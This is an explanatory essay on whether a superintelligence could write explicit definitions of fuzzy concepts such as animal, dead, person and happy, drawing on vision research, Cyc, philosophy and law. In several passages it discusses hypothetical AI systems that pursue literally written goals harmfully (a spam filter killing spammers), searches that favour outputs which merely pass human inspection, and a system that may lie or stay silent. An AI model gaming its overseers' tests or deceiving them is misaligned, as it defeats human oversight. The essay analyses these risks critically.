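# Whether a superintelligence could write explicit definitions of fuzzy human concepts, and how people could check them

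## What it means to hand-code a concept

To hand-code a concept is to write a rule, usually a computer program, for applying a word the way people do. This is easy for some words. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400, and a programmer can write that rule in one line of code. Nobody has managed anything similar for *animal*, *person*, *dead* or *happy*, although people use these words every day with little trouble.

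A fuzzy concept has clear members, clear non-members and borderline cases on which competent speakers hesitate or disagree. For the concept "photograph of an animal", a photograph of a dog is a clear member and a photograph of a teapot is a clear non-member. A photograph of a plate of cooked prawns is borderline, because people can know everything relevant about the plate and still disagree. A photograph of a distant speck that may be a bird or a toy kite is not borderline in this sense, because a better camera would show which it is.

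Builders of image software often run into ambiguous concepts. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that finds every object in a picture that matches a short phrase, and it lists what makes such phrases ambiguous. "Mouse" has two meanings, "cozy" is a matter of taste, and a "mirror" may or may not include its frame. The researchers collected test annotations from three experts and accepted more than one reading as valid.

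*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure fuzziness in laws and policies, and it also works for photographs. Each rater is asked about a case in two opposite wordings, and the two answers are averaged so that a yes counts as 1, a no as 0, and affirming neither wording as 0.5. If the average over all raters is x, the case scores 4x(1 − x). The score is 0 when all raters say yes or all say no, 0.36 when nine in ten say yes, and 1 when they split evenly. It is also 1 when every rater is undecided, which seems right because hesitation within one person and disagreement between people both mark a borderline case.

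### One concept in three forms

People can tell almost instantly whether a photograph shows an animal. *Rapid gist perception of meaningful real-life scenes* describes an experiment in which participants saw each picture for 20 milliseconds and were right 94% of the time. A machine can hold the concept of an animal as code, as trained weights, or as a written definition that a model interprets.

Code is the plainest case of an explicit specification, meaning a written rule or program that gives a verdict on whether, or how far, a concept applies, and whose steps a person can inspect. Forsyth and Fleck (1997), in *Body Plans*, wrote something close to one for a narrower concept, *horse*. Their program works like this:

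1. Keep the regions of the photograph that have the colour and texture of hide. If there are too few, answer no.
2. Find edges in those regions and pair up the nearly parallel ones, which gives straight strips that might be a body, a neck or a leg.
3. Join strips into pairs (body and neck, body and leg), then triples, then groups of four: a body, a neck and two legs. At each stage, drop any group whose measurements fall outside a permitted range.
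4. Answer yes if at least one group of four survives and the survivors make up a large enough share of the groups that reached the last test.

Anyone can read this program and see why it goes wrong. It misses a horse seen from above because the arrangement of neck and legs isn't visible, and a horse in front of a fence produces too many strips. Forsyth and Fleck estimate that, given 100 horse photographs and 1,000 others, the program would find about 15 of the horses and raise 7 false alarms. It was only partly hand-coded, since they chose the layout of parts themselves but fitted the permitted ranges to 102 sample groups from 38 images. They built the whole layout by hand for a related program that looked for unclothed people. Fleck's *Finding Naked People* reports that an early version found 43% of its targets, and calls the result unprecedented for its kind. *Animal* would be far harder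 to hand-code than either concept, because some animals, such as snakes, have no legs, and others, such as jellyfish, have no hide.

A learned concept is a model's ability to apply a concept, acquired from examples and stored in its numerical weights rather than in a written rule. In *Ultrafast Image Categorization in Biology and Neural Models*, Jérémie and Perrinet (2023) started with a network that could already sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They replaced its last layer with one that outputs the probability that a picture contains an animal, and trained that layer on 2,000 photographs, half of them with animals. Any picture that scored above 0.5 counted as containing an animal. The network classified 97% of new photographs correctly. It got 94% right on an older test set, on which people who see the pictures only briefly score about 80%.

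That is far better than the horse program, but nobody can read a definition of *animal* out of the weights. Jérémie and Perrinet count this lack of interpretability as a drawback of such networks. They also found that part of the success came from the surroundings, because photographs of animals seldom contain buildings or other artefacts. When they took the artefacts out of the non-animal pictures, accuracy fell but stayed above 80%. Photographs of humans were not labelled as photographs of animals, a choice that a biologist would dispute.

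A prose specification is a definition in ordinary language that a model interprets in each case. For the photographs, it might be: "The picture shows an animal if any part of a real animal is visible, alive or dead. Toys and drawings do not count." OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents moderation models that take a written policy and a piece of text and return a verdict with their reasoning. An ordinary moderation classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and never receives the policy behind the labels. With the newer models, a developer can change the rule by editing the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

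A prose specification still relies on learned concepts, even though anyone can read it. Words like "real", "visible" and "toy" are fuzzy too, and the interpreting model's weights determine how they are applied. In a study that Dong and colleagues cite, Clifford and colleagues (2026) found that different interpreters applying the same written "constitution", a list of principles, agreed only 73% of the time. Clifford and colleagues concluded that one can evaluate such principles only together with their interpreter. Anyone who wants to inspect the whole rule therefore has to inspect the weights as well.

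### The input language

Every specification has an input language, which is the form in which it receives cases. This may be pixels, sentences, descriptions of physical states, or a model's own internal categories. The same concept needs a different program for each input language.

The horse program takes photographs of at most 128 by 192 pixels, so its test for hide colour is useless on the sentence "The mare would not leave her stall". A program for sentences has to connect *mare* with *horse*, and it must not find a horse in "clothes horse" or in "no horse has ever lived here". A program for physical descriptions, given a list of particles and their positions, would have to work out which particles belong to the same object before it could identify any animals.

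The input language also limits which distinctions a definition can draw. If a stuffed fox and a live one produce the same pixels, no program over pixels can tell them apart. Strictly, a program over pixels defines *looks like an animal in a photograph*. A program over physical states could distinguish the two foxes, which is one reason people who worry about very powerful systems tend to want that kind. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, which describes the ideal as a function that takes "a complete but purely physical description of the universe" and returns how good that universe is by human standards.

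If a program defines animals in one line by pointing to a category that a model already has, it still relies on a learned concept and is only as correct as that concept.

### Why the wording matters

People seldom need to define their words, because the listener fills in what the speaker left out. A program pursues its goal as written. If the rule is "leave no person dead" and the programmer has defined *dead* as having no heartbeat, the program could satisfy the rule by making the hearts of corpses beat.

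Armstrong (2014), in *AI risk, new executive summary*, gives two examples of systems that follow their written goals in ways their programmers didn't intend. A very powerful spam filter could reduce spam by having all the spammers killed. A system built to raise happiness as measured by surveys could publicly execute anyone who reports being unhappy. Armstrong grants that such a system may understand perfectly well what its programmers meant, but its goal would still be what they literally wrote, so they would have to put human value "unambiguously and without error into computer code". Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, thinks the point is mainly useful for lay readers, who may suppose that a rule is easy to code because it is short in English. Researchers, Sotala writes, should already know that concepts in general are complicated, including happiness.

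The best-known illustration is Yudkowsky's 2007 story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which someone in a wheelchair has an elderly mother trapped in a burning building. This person has an Outcome Pump, a device that makes a chosen outcome more probable by resetting time whenever something else happens. The user can't give it instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and some pattern matching. The user holds up a photograph of the mother, has the device pick out her whole body, and sets the goal as getting her far from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body far from the centre, which meets the goal. The pump also has a button for users who regret their wish, and it steers away from futures in which anyone presses it, but a burning beam kills the user before they can press it.

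If the user forbids explosions, in Yudkowsky's telling, the mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each further patch adds one more judgement the user never thought to mention, and the wish grows towards a giant table that rates every possible course of events.

How much harm the same faulty rule does depends on how strongly the pump applies it. The pump keeps each outcome with a probability that the user sets, and otherwise starts again, so an outcome's final odds are its ordinary odds multiplied by its chance of being kept. If heads is kept 1% of the time and tails 99%, a fair coin lands tails by 99 to 1. In the fire, suppose a neighbour has a one in ten chance of carrying the mother 30 metres away, and an explosion has a one in a million chance of throwing her 100 metres. The rescue starts out 100,000 times more likely. If the chance of being kept rises in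 proportion to distance, the explosion gains a factor of about three and the rescue is still far more likely. If the user makes 100 metres a million times more likely to be kept than 30, the explosion becomes ten times more likely than the rescue.

This push is called optimisation pressure. A capable system searches for situations that score well under a rule, and in doing so finds the rule's errors. Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, makes the general case with a search through possible futures, ranked by how good they seem on inspection. The best of a thousand random futures will hardly ever be one that merely seems good, because such futures are rare. It won't be a good one either, since finding one of those might take a trillion. As the search widens, the top of the ranking fills with futures that are excellent at passing the inspection. The same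 problem applies to the horse program. A capable system asked for pictures that pass it would not need a horse, because a few strips of brown leather in the right arrangement would probably do.

The failure in the burning building example was mostly an omission. The user wanted the mother alive but asked only that she be far from the building. A perfect definition of *dead* would not have prevented this, because the request never mentioned death. But the obvious repair, adding "and she must not be dead", needs that definition, and Yudkowsky goes straight on to cases where it is hard to say whether someone is dead, such as a severed head that a cryonics team is waiting to freeze. Good definitions are necessary for a safe rule of this kind, but far from sufficient.

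### The argument and its three questions

The argument is that people cannot write explicit specifications of fuzzy concepts such as *person* or *dead*, but a superintelligence might be able to. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task, including programming. The argument raises three separate questions.

For small photographs, a correct specification exists almost trivially. There are finitely many pictures of 128 by 192 pixels with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, though their number has more than 177,000 digits. If every picture has a right verdict, which may be "borderline", then a table of all the verdicts is a correct specification. Yudkowsky argues similarly about values. A brain is finite, so some finite message describes every judgement its owner would make, though the length of the shortest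 such message (the Kolmogorov complexity of those judgements) may be enormous. This argument covers one person's judgements. Where people differ, somebody has to decide what "correct" means before we can say whether a correct specification exists.

Nobody can fill in that table, so a programmer would have to find something much shorter that gives the same verdicts. In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, thought it "implausibly difficult" to directly program a rule that identifies cats in images, but possible to build a system that learns to do it. Barnett quotes the passage while arguing that language models had since come close to supplying a usable function even for human values, which Yudkowsky disputes. The institute's remark doesn't settle whether the obstacle is the concept or the limits of the programmers. The argument's second sentence is a guess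 that it is the programmers, and the burning-building story gives no evidence against that guess. In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky insists that the essay is about how much information human values contain and makes no claim about what a superintelligence could understand.

If a superintelligence handed over a million lines of code as the definition of *person*, the code might be exactly right and nobody would be able to tell. Barnett values an explicit function over mere understanding because a system that understands may lie or stay silent, whereas people can run a function and look at the answers. But they can run it only on some cases, which they choose by their own criteria. If the system was searching for code that people would accept, it was optimizing the code to pass their tests, which put the code under the same pressure as the futures in Armstrong's search.

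## What a definition of person, animal, dead or happy would have to settle

Each word requires the writer of a definition to make a different kind of decision. *Animal* has a scientific definition, but lawmakers and ordinary speakers often ignore it. The boundary of *dead* changes as medicine changes. People disagree on moral grounds about what counts as a *person*, and nobody can directly observe whether someone else is *happy*.

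### Animal

To a biologist, animals are a single branch of the tree of life. The branch includes humans as well as sponges, which have no mouth, nerves or muscles and spend their adult lives fixed to one spot. The word has a different meaning on a café's "No animals" sign, which applies to dogs but not to customers or the prawns in the kitchen.

Lawmakers define "animal" to suit each statute. The US Animal Welfare Act regulates how laboratories, dealers and exhibitors treat the animals they hold. Its definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture*, covers "any live or dead dog", cat, monkey, guinea pig, hamster or rabbit, and any other warm-blooded animal that the Secretary of Agriculture determines is for use in research, in exhibitions or as a pet. It excludes birds, rats and mice bred for research, as well as farm animals raised for food. Under the Act, a dead dog is an animal, but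 a live frog and a laboratory mouse are not. Congress had no doubt about what a mouse is when it excluded research-bred mice in 2002, and it also ordered a report on what including them would cost laboratories.

In *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022), the California Court of Appeal had to decide whether a bumblebee is a fish. California's Endangered Species Act protects birds, mammals, fish, amphibians, reptiles and plants, but doesn't list insects separately. The state's Fish and Game Code, however, counts any invertebrate as a "fish", because legislators widened the definition in 1969 so that officials could control the harvest of starfish, sea urchins and sponges. The judges acknowledged that people commonly take fish to live in water and that the definition was ambiguous, but they ruled that the state could consider four bumblebee species for protection.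 The state had already been protecting a land snail since 1980, and the snail could only have qualified as a fish.

A program that copied either definition would be right for its statute and wrong almost everywhere else.

### Dead

Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors could judge death solely by whether a person's heart and breathing had stopped for good. Then ventilators made it possible to keep the heart and lungs going in a body whose brain had stopped working. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model law that most US states have adopted in some form, therefore counts a person as dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing, or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem".

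Neither criterion is fully precise. Whether a heart has stopped irreversibly depends on what doctors can do, and they may be able to restart a heart today that they could not have restarted in 1900. It also depends on what they intend to try. Surgeons who recover organs after a heart has stopped wait only a few minutes. Resuscitation might occasionally still work at that point, but nobody is going to attempt it. The other criterion refers to the entire brain, but some patients who meet the usual bedside tests for brain death still release hormones from the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. Doctors declare them dead, although on a literal reading of the law they are not. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted the Act, set out to revise it in 2021 and paused the work in 2023 because the participants could not agree.

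In December 2013 doctors in Oakland, California, declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead after complications from throat surgery, and the county issued a death certificate. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law bars doctors from using the brain criterion if it would violate the patient's religious beliefs. She stayed on a ventilator there and began puberty. She was legally dead in California but legally alive in New Jersey until June 2018, when she died by New Jersey's standard as well. Part of the dispute was about facts, since one neurologist came to believe that she sometimes responded to her mother, but a brain scan could not have settled which law a state should have.

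### Person

The same section of the U.S. Code that leaves mice out of "animal" defines "person" to include a corporation, a trust and an estate, so the property someone leaves at death can count as a person. Lawyers find this convenient because an estate can then owe money and hold a licence. The definition causes little confusion because hardly anyone equates dissolving a company with killing a person.

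Moral disagreement is much harder to settle with a definition. Two people can agree on every biological fact about a foetus at twenty weeks and still disagree about whether it is a person, because calling it a person makes a claim about what others may do to it. Some people think personhood starts at conception, others when the foetus could survive outside the womb, and others at birth. In 1973 the philosopher Mary Anne Warren proposed looking for traits such as consciousness, reasoning and self-awareness, which a foetus mostly lacks. A newborn baby also lacks several of these traits, but few people would conclude that it is not a person.

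Courts and legislatures keep having to decide whether new kinds of things count as persons. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled, five to two, that an elephant named Happy was not a person with a right to challenge her confinement in the Bronx Zoo. In 2024 Alabama's supreme court held that frozen embryos were children under the state's law on the wrongful death of a minor. The same year, Utah passed a law that forbids its government entities to recognise artificial intelligence, bodies of water, plants or the weather as legal persons.

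Anyone who writes a definition of *person* takes a side in these disputes, even a programmer who tries to avoid choosing by copying whatever most people think.

### Happy

People who study happiness use the word in at least three senses. People are happy in the first sense if their experience is more pleasant than unpleasant, and in the second if they judge their life as a whole to be going well. In the third sense, they are happy if their desires are fulfilled, though philosophers more often offer this as a theory of what makes a life good for someone. Suppose a man enjoys his days and is content with his marriage, but his wife has been deceiving him for years. He is happy in the first two senses, but in the third he lacks something he badly wants, an honest marriage, without knowing it.

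Surveys based on different accounts of happiness also rank countries differently. Finland has come first year after year in the World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by how people rate their lives from 0 to 10. When the polling company Gallup asks whether people laughed, rested well and enjoyed themselves the day before, Latin American countries such as Paraguay and Panama have often led. A programmer has to choose which of these counts as happiness before the data can show whether Finns or Paraguayans are happier.

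Even after choosing an account of happiness, a researcher has only indirect evidence of whether someone is happy, such as answers, smiles, hormone levels and brain scans. A biologist who doubts whether something is a sponge can cut it open, but there is no comparable way to check a report of happiness. A definition in terms of physical states would need a theory of which brain states feel pleasant. The choice of account matters a great deal once a powerful system acts on it. If happiness is only pleasant experience, a drug or a machine that supplies the right sensations would be enough, yet many people say they would refuse such a machine.

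### How people sort ordinary things

Uncontroversial words are also hard to define by a list of features. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 400 psychology students to list the attributes of everyday items, 20 from each of six categories: furniture, vehicle, fruit, weapon, vegetable and clothing. Each student described six items, with a minute and a half for each, and every item got 20 descriptions. A traditional definition needs attributes that all members share and outsiders lack. In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two, none did. The shared attributes also did little to exclude outsiders. The one for fruit, for example, was "you eat it", which is also true of vegetables.

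Family resemblance, a pattern named by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, held the categories together. If four things have the features AB, BC, CD and DE, each shares a feature with a neighbour, but no feature is common to all four. To measure this, Rosch and Mervis scored each attribute by how many of the 20 items in a category had it, then added up the scores of each item's attributes. People tended to rate items with higher totals as more typical of the category, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical, which included skates and an elevator, had 2. Rosch and Mervis think this explains why people feel sure that a common core exists even when they can't name it, since the word "vehicle" makes them think of cars and buses, which share many attributes.

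When the researchers used pictures of narrower categories (chairs, cars and lamps), many more attributes applied to every member. This may partly explain why Forsyth and Fleck had some success with *horse*, which is about as specific as *chair*, while *animal* is as broad as *furniture*.

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) tested category boundaries by asking thirty students yes-or-no questions about 540 pairs, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and repeating the questions some weeks later. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't. They disagreed with one another about bookends, and they often changed their own answers on items like this. The rate of changed answers reached 22% for borderline items, according to *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter.

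Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of these items and found that 324 of them, about two thirds, had received a yes between 5% and 95% of the time. The lists ran from typical members to unrelated things, so this proportion is weak evidence of how much of the world is borderline. Hampton also found that typicality ratings from a separate group predicted the yes-or-no answers well, with a correlation of 0.89. The exceptions matter for anyone who hopes to use science to define *animal*. Students called sponges and sea anemones animals more often than their typicality predicted, and called whales fish less often, which suggests that they gave some weight to what they had learned in biology. But they also called yeast, which is a fungus, an animal more often than predicted.

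People's deference to biology also has limits. In an earlier experiment that Hampton describes, people read about an animal whose parents were both zebras but which, after being fed a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third agreed that it was really a zebra.

### Four sources of fuzziness

The ambiguity score by Dong and colleagues does not distinguish hesitation from disagreement, but someone writing a specification needs to know what makes a case fuzzy because the remedies differ.

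Some of the variation in people's answers comes from context. A television may count as furniture to someone planning the look of a room but not to someone counting electrical sockets. If context explained most borderline cases, a programmer could reduce the fuzziness by adding the purpose of the question as an input. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, tested this with three groups of 20 students, who sorted 24 words for each of eight categories. One group got no purpose, another got technical purposes, such as tax rules for furniture or environmental monitoring for fish, and the third got practical ones, such as a shop's stock list. Minority answers made up 18.6% of the total without a purpose, 18.0% with a technical one and 17.1% with a practical one, differences small enough to be chance. Students who had a purpose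 were no more consistent with themselves either. The clearest exception was *tool* in a department store, where minority answers fell from 21% to 17%, perhaps because students could picture which counter sold what.

A stated purpose can still change the answer completely, as the bumblebees show, when it comes with its own rules. Most everyday purposes don't.

Disagreement between people is different from vagueness. The debate over foetuses is an extreme example, since many on either side have no doubts at all. In such cases the program would need to be told, as an extra input, whose concept to apply. A concept is vague when one person with a fixed purpose and all the facts still hesitates over whether it applies. *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026) explains that vagueness comes in more than one form. With *tall*, the only open question is where to put the cut-off on a single scale. With a word like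 *intelligent*, speakers also have to choose which qualities count and how to weigh them, and *happy* seems to be of this kind.

The retest figures give a rough idea of how much stable disagreement and individual wavering each contribute to the split in answers. For words in the middle of the typicality scale, Hampton and colleagues found that about 35% of answers went against the majority, and that students gave the same answer three or four weeks later about 82% of the time. Students would have repeated their answers only about 55% of the time if each had a 65% chance of giving the majority answer on each occasion, and nearly always if each held a firm view. The real figure is in between, so both contribute.

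The last source is cases nobody has considered. Philosophers call this open texture, and Égré describes the same problem in image classifiers, when a new picture fits none of the categories the model has learned. A complete record of how people used the word *dead* in 1900 would not have covered a warm body on a ventilator after the brain had stopped working. People had to decide that case when it arose. If someone someday copies a human mind onto two computers, the way people now use the word *person* will not settle how many persons there are.

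### What a correct specification could aim at

A programmer might want a yes or no for every case. Some philosophers, called epistemicists, believe that every vague word has a sharp boundary and that people just don't know where it is. If they are right, a correct yes-or-no specification exists for *tall* and for *person*, though possibly nobody could ever confirm it. Critics find it hard to believe that there is a hidden fact about whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall. If there isn't, someone has to choose the boundary when a decision requires one. For example, a surgeon about to remove a donor's heart needs to know whether the donor is dead, and a degree of death, such as 0.6, wouldn't settle that.

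Other words, such as "happy", are better defined by degree, since one person can be happier than another. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. But a degree of membership is easy to confuse with typicality: a penguin is an atypical bird but still fully a bird. In another experiment by Hampton and colleagues, students judging whether an item belonged to a category could answer "not at all", "completely" or one of seven grades in between. Even for items in the middle of the typicality scale, they chose an in-between grade only 25 to 30% of the time. People seem to prefer a firm answer for categories such as furniture and fish, even when they disagree about what the answer is.

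A specification could instead predict the spread of human verdicts. The mathematician Émile Borel proposed something like this in 1907 for the word *heap*, and Égré illustrates it with *tall*. Suppose the cut-off for *tall* varies between judgements along a bell curve with a mean of 180 centimetres and a standard deviation of 5. The probability that someone counts as tall is then the probability that the cut-off falls below their height, which is 50% at 180 centimetres, 84% at 185 and 98% at 190. The main advantage is that people can measure this spread by asking one another, although scoring a program against a split vote raises its own problems. Someone has to choose whom to ask and when. The specification would also reproduce people's mistakes, so a perfect prediction of the students' answers would include every vote that yeast is an animal.

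A specification could avoid such mistakes by targeting the verdict people would reach if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter through. This is probably closest to what most people would want from a system that acts on *person* or *happy*. But nobody can observe such a verdict, and people may still disagree after reflection. Hampton and colleagues had some students explain the purpose aloud and spend a minute considering how to classify. When the purpose was technical, 21% of these students' answers were minority answers, compared with 18% among students who had only read the instructions. This is weak evidence, since a minute is not much reflection and the comparison was only partly significant, but decades of argument about abortion also suggest that reflection may not produce agreement. A specification with this target might have to return several verdicts, one for each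 starting point from which people reason.

Definitions with different targets can classify the same creature differently. A definition based on descent gives a yes-or-no answer about whether the zebra on the special diet is a zebra. A definition that predicts human verdicts gives a one-third probability that people would call it a zebra. A definition could also target what people would say after studying genetics for a year, but nobody knows what they would say about this animal.

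### Messy histories and short definitions

Kovařík's *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions* gives a reason to expect that no short rule will meet any of these targets for certain words. The example is *cooperation*, with a history that Kovařík admits is made up. In this history, people found various ways to make their dealings go better, and somebody called one of them "cooperation". Others stretched the word to similar practices, then to practices similar to those, until it covered an irregular cluster of behaviours and situations. Because accidents shaped the boundary, a formula that reproduces it must be complicated enough to account for them, so a simple definition will fail somewhere.

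Simple definitions of cooperation fail in this way. Defining it as "maximising joint welfare" includes two people who each do their best but never meet. If the definition also requires them to interact, it still includes a rich man whom the state forces to share his money. Members of the mafia cooperate with one another, and everyone else is worse off.

The argument applies only to concepts that usage created. Kovařík contrasts *cooperation* with *lightning*, which existed before people named it. By that standard, the biologist's *animal* is closer to lightning, since common descent determines what belongs to the branch whatever people call it, while the *animal* on a café's door sign is closer to cooperation. Usage has also shaped *person*, through centuries of law, religion and politics.

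Kovařík presents the argument with low confidence. One commenter objected that it is hard to prove that no short definition exists, and that people sometimes come up with surprisingly good ones. Another recommended looking for a new, precise concept near the fuzzy one, as mathematicians did with *function* and *polyhedron*. Kovařík agrees, as long as people remember that the new concept is not the original one. A game theorist's concept of *cooperation* may be more useful than the everyday one, but a system that protects "persons" in an improved technical sense might not protect everyone people had in mind.

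The essay's argument supports a weaker claim than its title. Accidents of history set a minimum length for a definition, but no maximum. Suppose that a word's boundary depends on a million independent accidents, each of which could have gone one of two ways. Recording them all takes a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. A definition would also need rules for how each accident moved the boundary and a way to recognise the cases in its input language, and these could take far more space. Nobody could think up a definition that long over a weekend, but the argument doesn't rule it out. Kovařík advises defining the word precisely in one setting, finding out how far that definition holds, and writing another where it breaks down. Following this advice would produce a long definition made up of short ones, each with a note on where it applies.

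Whoever writes such a file would lack most of the word's history, because nobody recorded the accidents that shaped it. They would have to infer the effects of those accidents from how people use the word now. People keep changing how they use it, so the file, like a dictionary, would need a date.

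## Why people have not managed to write such definitions

Philosophers have looked for definitions of everyday words for about 2,400 years, and programmers for about 60. Philosophers wrote in ordinary language, the builders of the Cyc system wrote in formal logic, and vision researchers wrote code that takes pixels as input. None of them produced a definition of a word like *person* or *animal* that matches the way people use it. Some of the obstacles would hinder any programmer, while others come from humans' limited patience and self-knowledge.

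### Philosophers and their counterexamples

In Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks people who confidently use words such as *courage* and *piety* to define them. They offer a definition, Socrates finds a case that it gets wrong, and the conversation often ends without an answer. Later philosophers developed this into a method called conceptual analysis, in which they look for conditions that are individually necessary, meaning that everything under the concept meets each one, and jointly sufficient, meaning that anything that meets them all falls under the concept. Because such a definition has to hold in every case, a single counterexample refutes it.

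Plato's definition of man has a famous counterexample. According to *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition), Diogenes Laertius's ancient collection of philosophers' lives, Plato defined man as a featherless two-legged animal, and his audience applauded. Diogenes the Cynic, a rival philosopher, then plucked a fowl and brought it into the lecture room as "Plato's man". Somebody added "having broad nails" to the definition. *A Joke in Diogenes Laertius* (2007) traces the original definition to Plato's dialogue *Statesman*.

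The repair excludes the chicken but doesn't fix the definition's other errors. A man who has lost a leg, for example, still doesn't meet it. Diogenes had to create his counterexample by plucking the chicken, since chickens normally have feathers. Until then, the definition may have classified nearly every creature in Athens correctly.

Philosophers have had the same trouble with *knowledge*. Many once defined it as justified true belief. But suppose you look at a clock at three o'clock, and it shows the right time only because it stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief is true and you have a good reason for it, yet most philosophers would deny that you know the time. After Edmund Gettier published two cases of this kind in 1963, philosophers added conditions, such as that the belief must not rest on a falsehood. They then found counterexamples to those definitions too, and none has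 won general acceptance.

Wittgenstein, who gave family resemblance its name, suspected that many words have no single feature common to everything they describe. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he asked readers to compare board games, card games, ball games and athletic contests. Many games have a winner, but a child throwing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses. Wittgenstein looked for a feature that all games share and found none, which doesn't prove that none exists. In 1978 the philosopher Bernard Suits proposed that playing a game means voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole by hand but agrees to use a club. The definition covers far more games than one might expect, though critics object that children playing house don't seem to be overcoming any obstacle.

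Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980), in *Against definitions*, argued that definitions play little part even in the minds of people who use words correctly. *In defense of definitions* (Pitt, 1999) sets out their arguments to rebut them, and reports that the arguments had persuaded most cognitive scientists. One argument is that a chain of definitions eventually reaches words that have no definition. For example, a bachelor is an unmarried man, and an unmarried man is an adult human male without a spouse. Empiricist philosophers expected the last words in the chain to describe sensations and movements. Fodor and colleagues answered that nobody had given a convincing definition that translates an ordinary non-sensory word into sensory terms. A program that finds animals in photographs would have to contain a translation of this kind.

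They also tested whether people break words down into their definitions when reading. If people did, sentences containing words with more complex definitions should be harder to understand, but the experiments showed no such difference.

Pitt thinks that the experiments were flawed and that definitions can be useful without connecting words to the world. For instance, defining a bachelor as an unmarried man excludes wives, even if nobody has explained how to recognise a man. Pitt may be right about language, but a program that has to find the bachelors at a party also needs a way to recognise men and marriages. The experiments don't settle the matter for programmers either, because they concern how people think, and a program could reproduce people's verdicts in a different way.

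### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a project to write down common sense by hand. Encyclopaedias leave out what every reader already knows, and Lenat wanted computers to have that knowledge first. One example in *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), an article on the project's first decade, is that you have to be awake to eat. Another is that if you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, each half is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

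Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how the staff wrote such assertions:

1. They read ordinary texts and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. If someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse. Change "head" to "roof" and it refers to the barn.
2. They wrote down the missing knowledge: horses have heads, and barns have roofs but no heads.
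3. They generalised it as far as it stayed true by default, for example to "animals have heads". Sponges and jellyfish are exceptions.
4. They translated it into logic. "People love their children" becomes (∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)). In words, anyone who is a person and has a child loves that child.
5. They checked it against what Cyc already contained. If two assertions clashed, they assigned each to the context in which it held, such as a particular period of years.

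The Cyc team's estimates of how much it would have to write kept growing. In WIRED's 1994 interview *CYC-O*, Lenat explained why the number of rules thought necessary for common sense had risen from one million to two million and then four million: "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are." He said the team would have to add another 20 to 40 million pieces of common knowledge over the next decade. By 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years writing a million axioms by hand. By 2023 the project had used 2,000 person-years, and Liu's 2025 retrospective, *Cyc*, puts the total at 30 million rules and $200 million. At 2,000 working hours a year, the work took about 12 minutes per rule in the first decade and 8 minutes over the whole project, so it never became dramatically faster.

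People could check Cyc's reasoning. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Cyc could infer that the person is smiling, because daughters are children, people love their children, a first step is an achievement, the achievements of people we love make us happy, and happy people smile. The conclusion is only likely, since each rule has exceptions. Cyc could print every step and the source of every rule. According to Lenat and Marcus, it often produced arguments a hundred steps long within seconds. *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for commercial work.

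The original plan was that once Cyc had enough common sense, it would learn the rest by reading and then by running its own experiments. That never happened, and Liu judges that the project failed. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) is more sympathetic to the approach, but concedes that Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp, the company that built it, possibly because the system was closed. The failure is also harder to interpret because Cycorp never published a systematic evaluation, so outsiders can't tell how often Cyc's common sense was right.

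Cyc is also weaker evidence about definitions than its size suggests, because most of the 2,000 person-years went into describing what follows when a concept applies, and very little into how to tell whether it applies. In the example of the first step, Cyc receives the situation as a list of logical statements, one of which is is-a(p, Person), so somebody has already decided that p is a person. The rules cover what usually follows from being a person, such as loving one's children. They are little help in deciding whether a frozen embryo is a person, or whether a shape in a photograph is one. Lenat and Marcus even doubt that English can express what a cat looks like.

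### Vision before 2012

A separate field, computer vision, worked on recognition. In 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT planned a summer project in which students would build a significant part of a visual system, which was eventually meant to name the objects in a picture. Researchers were still working on object recognition decades later.

By the 2000s, researchers usually split the task in two. They designed the features, which are the measurements a program takes from a picture, by hand. David Lowe's SIFT, from 1999, was among the most widely used sets of features. It divides a small patch of the image into a four-by-four grid. In each cell it tallies the directions in which brightness changes, sorted into eight bins, which gives 128 numbers per patch. Lowe chose these measurements so that they would change little if somebody rotated, enlarged or dimmed the picture. Another step combined the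 numbers from all patches into one long list.

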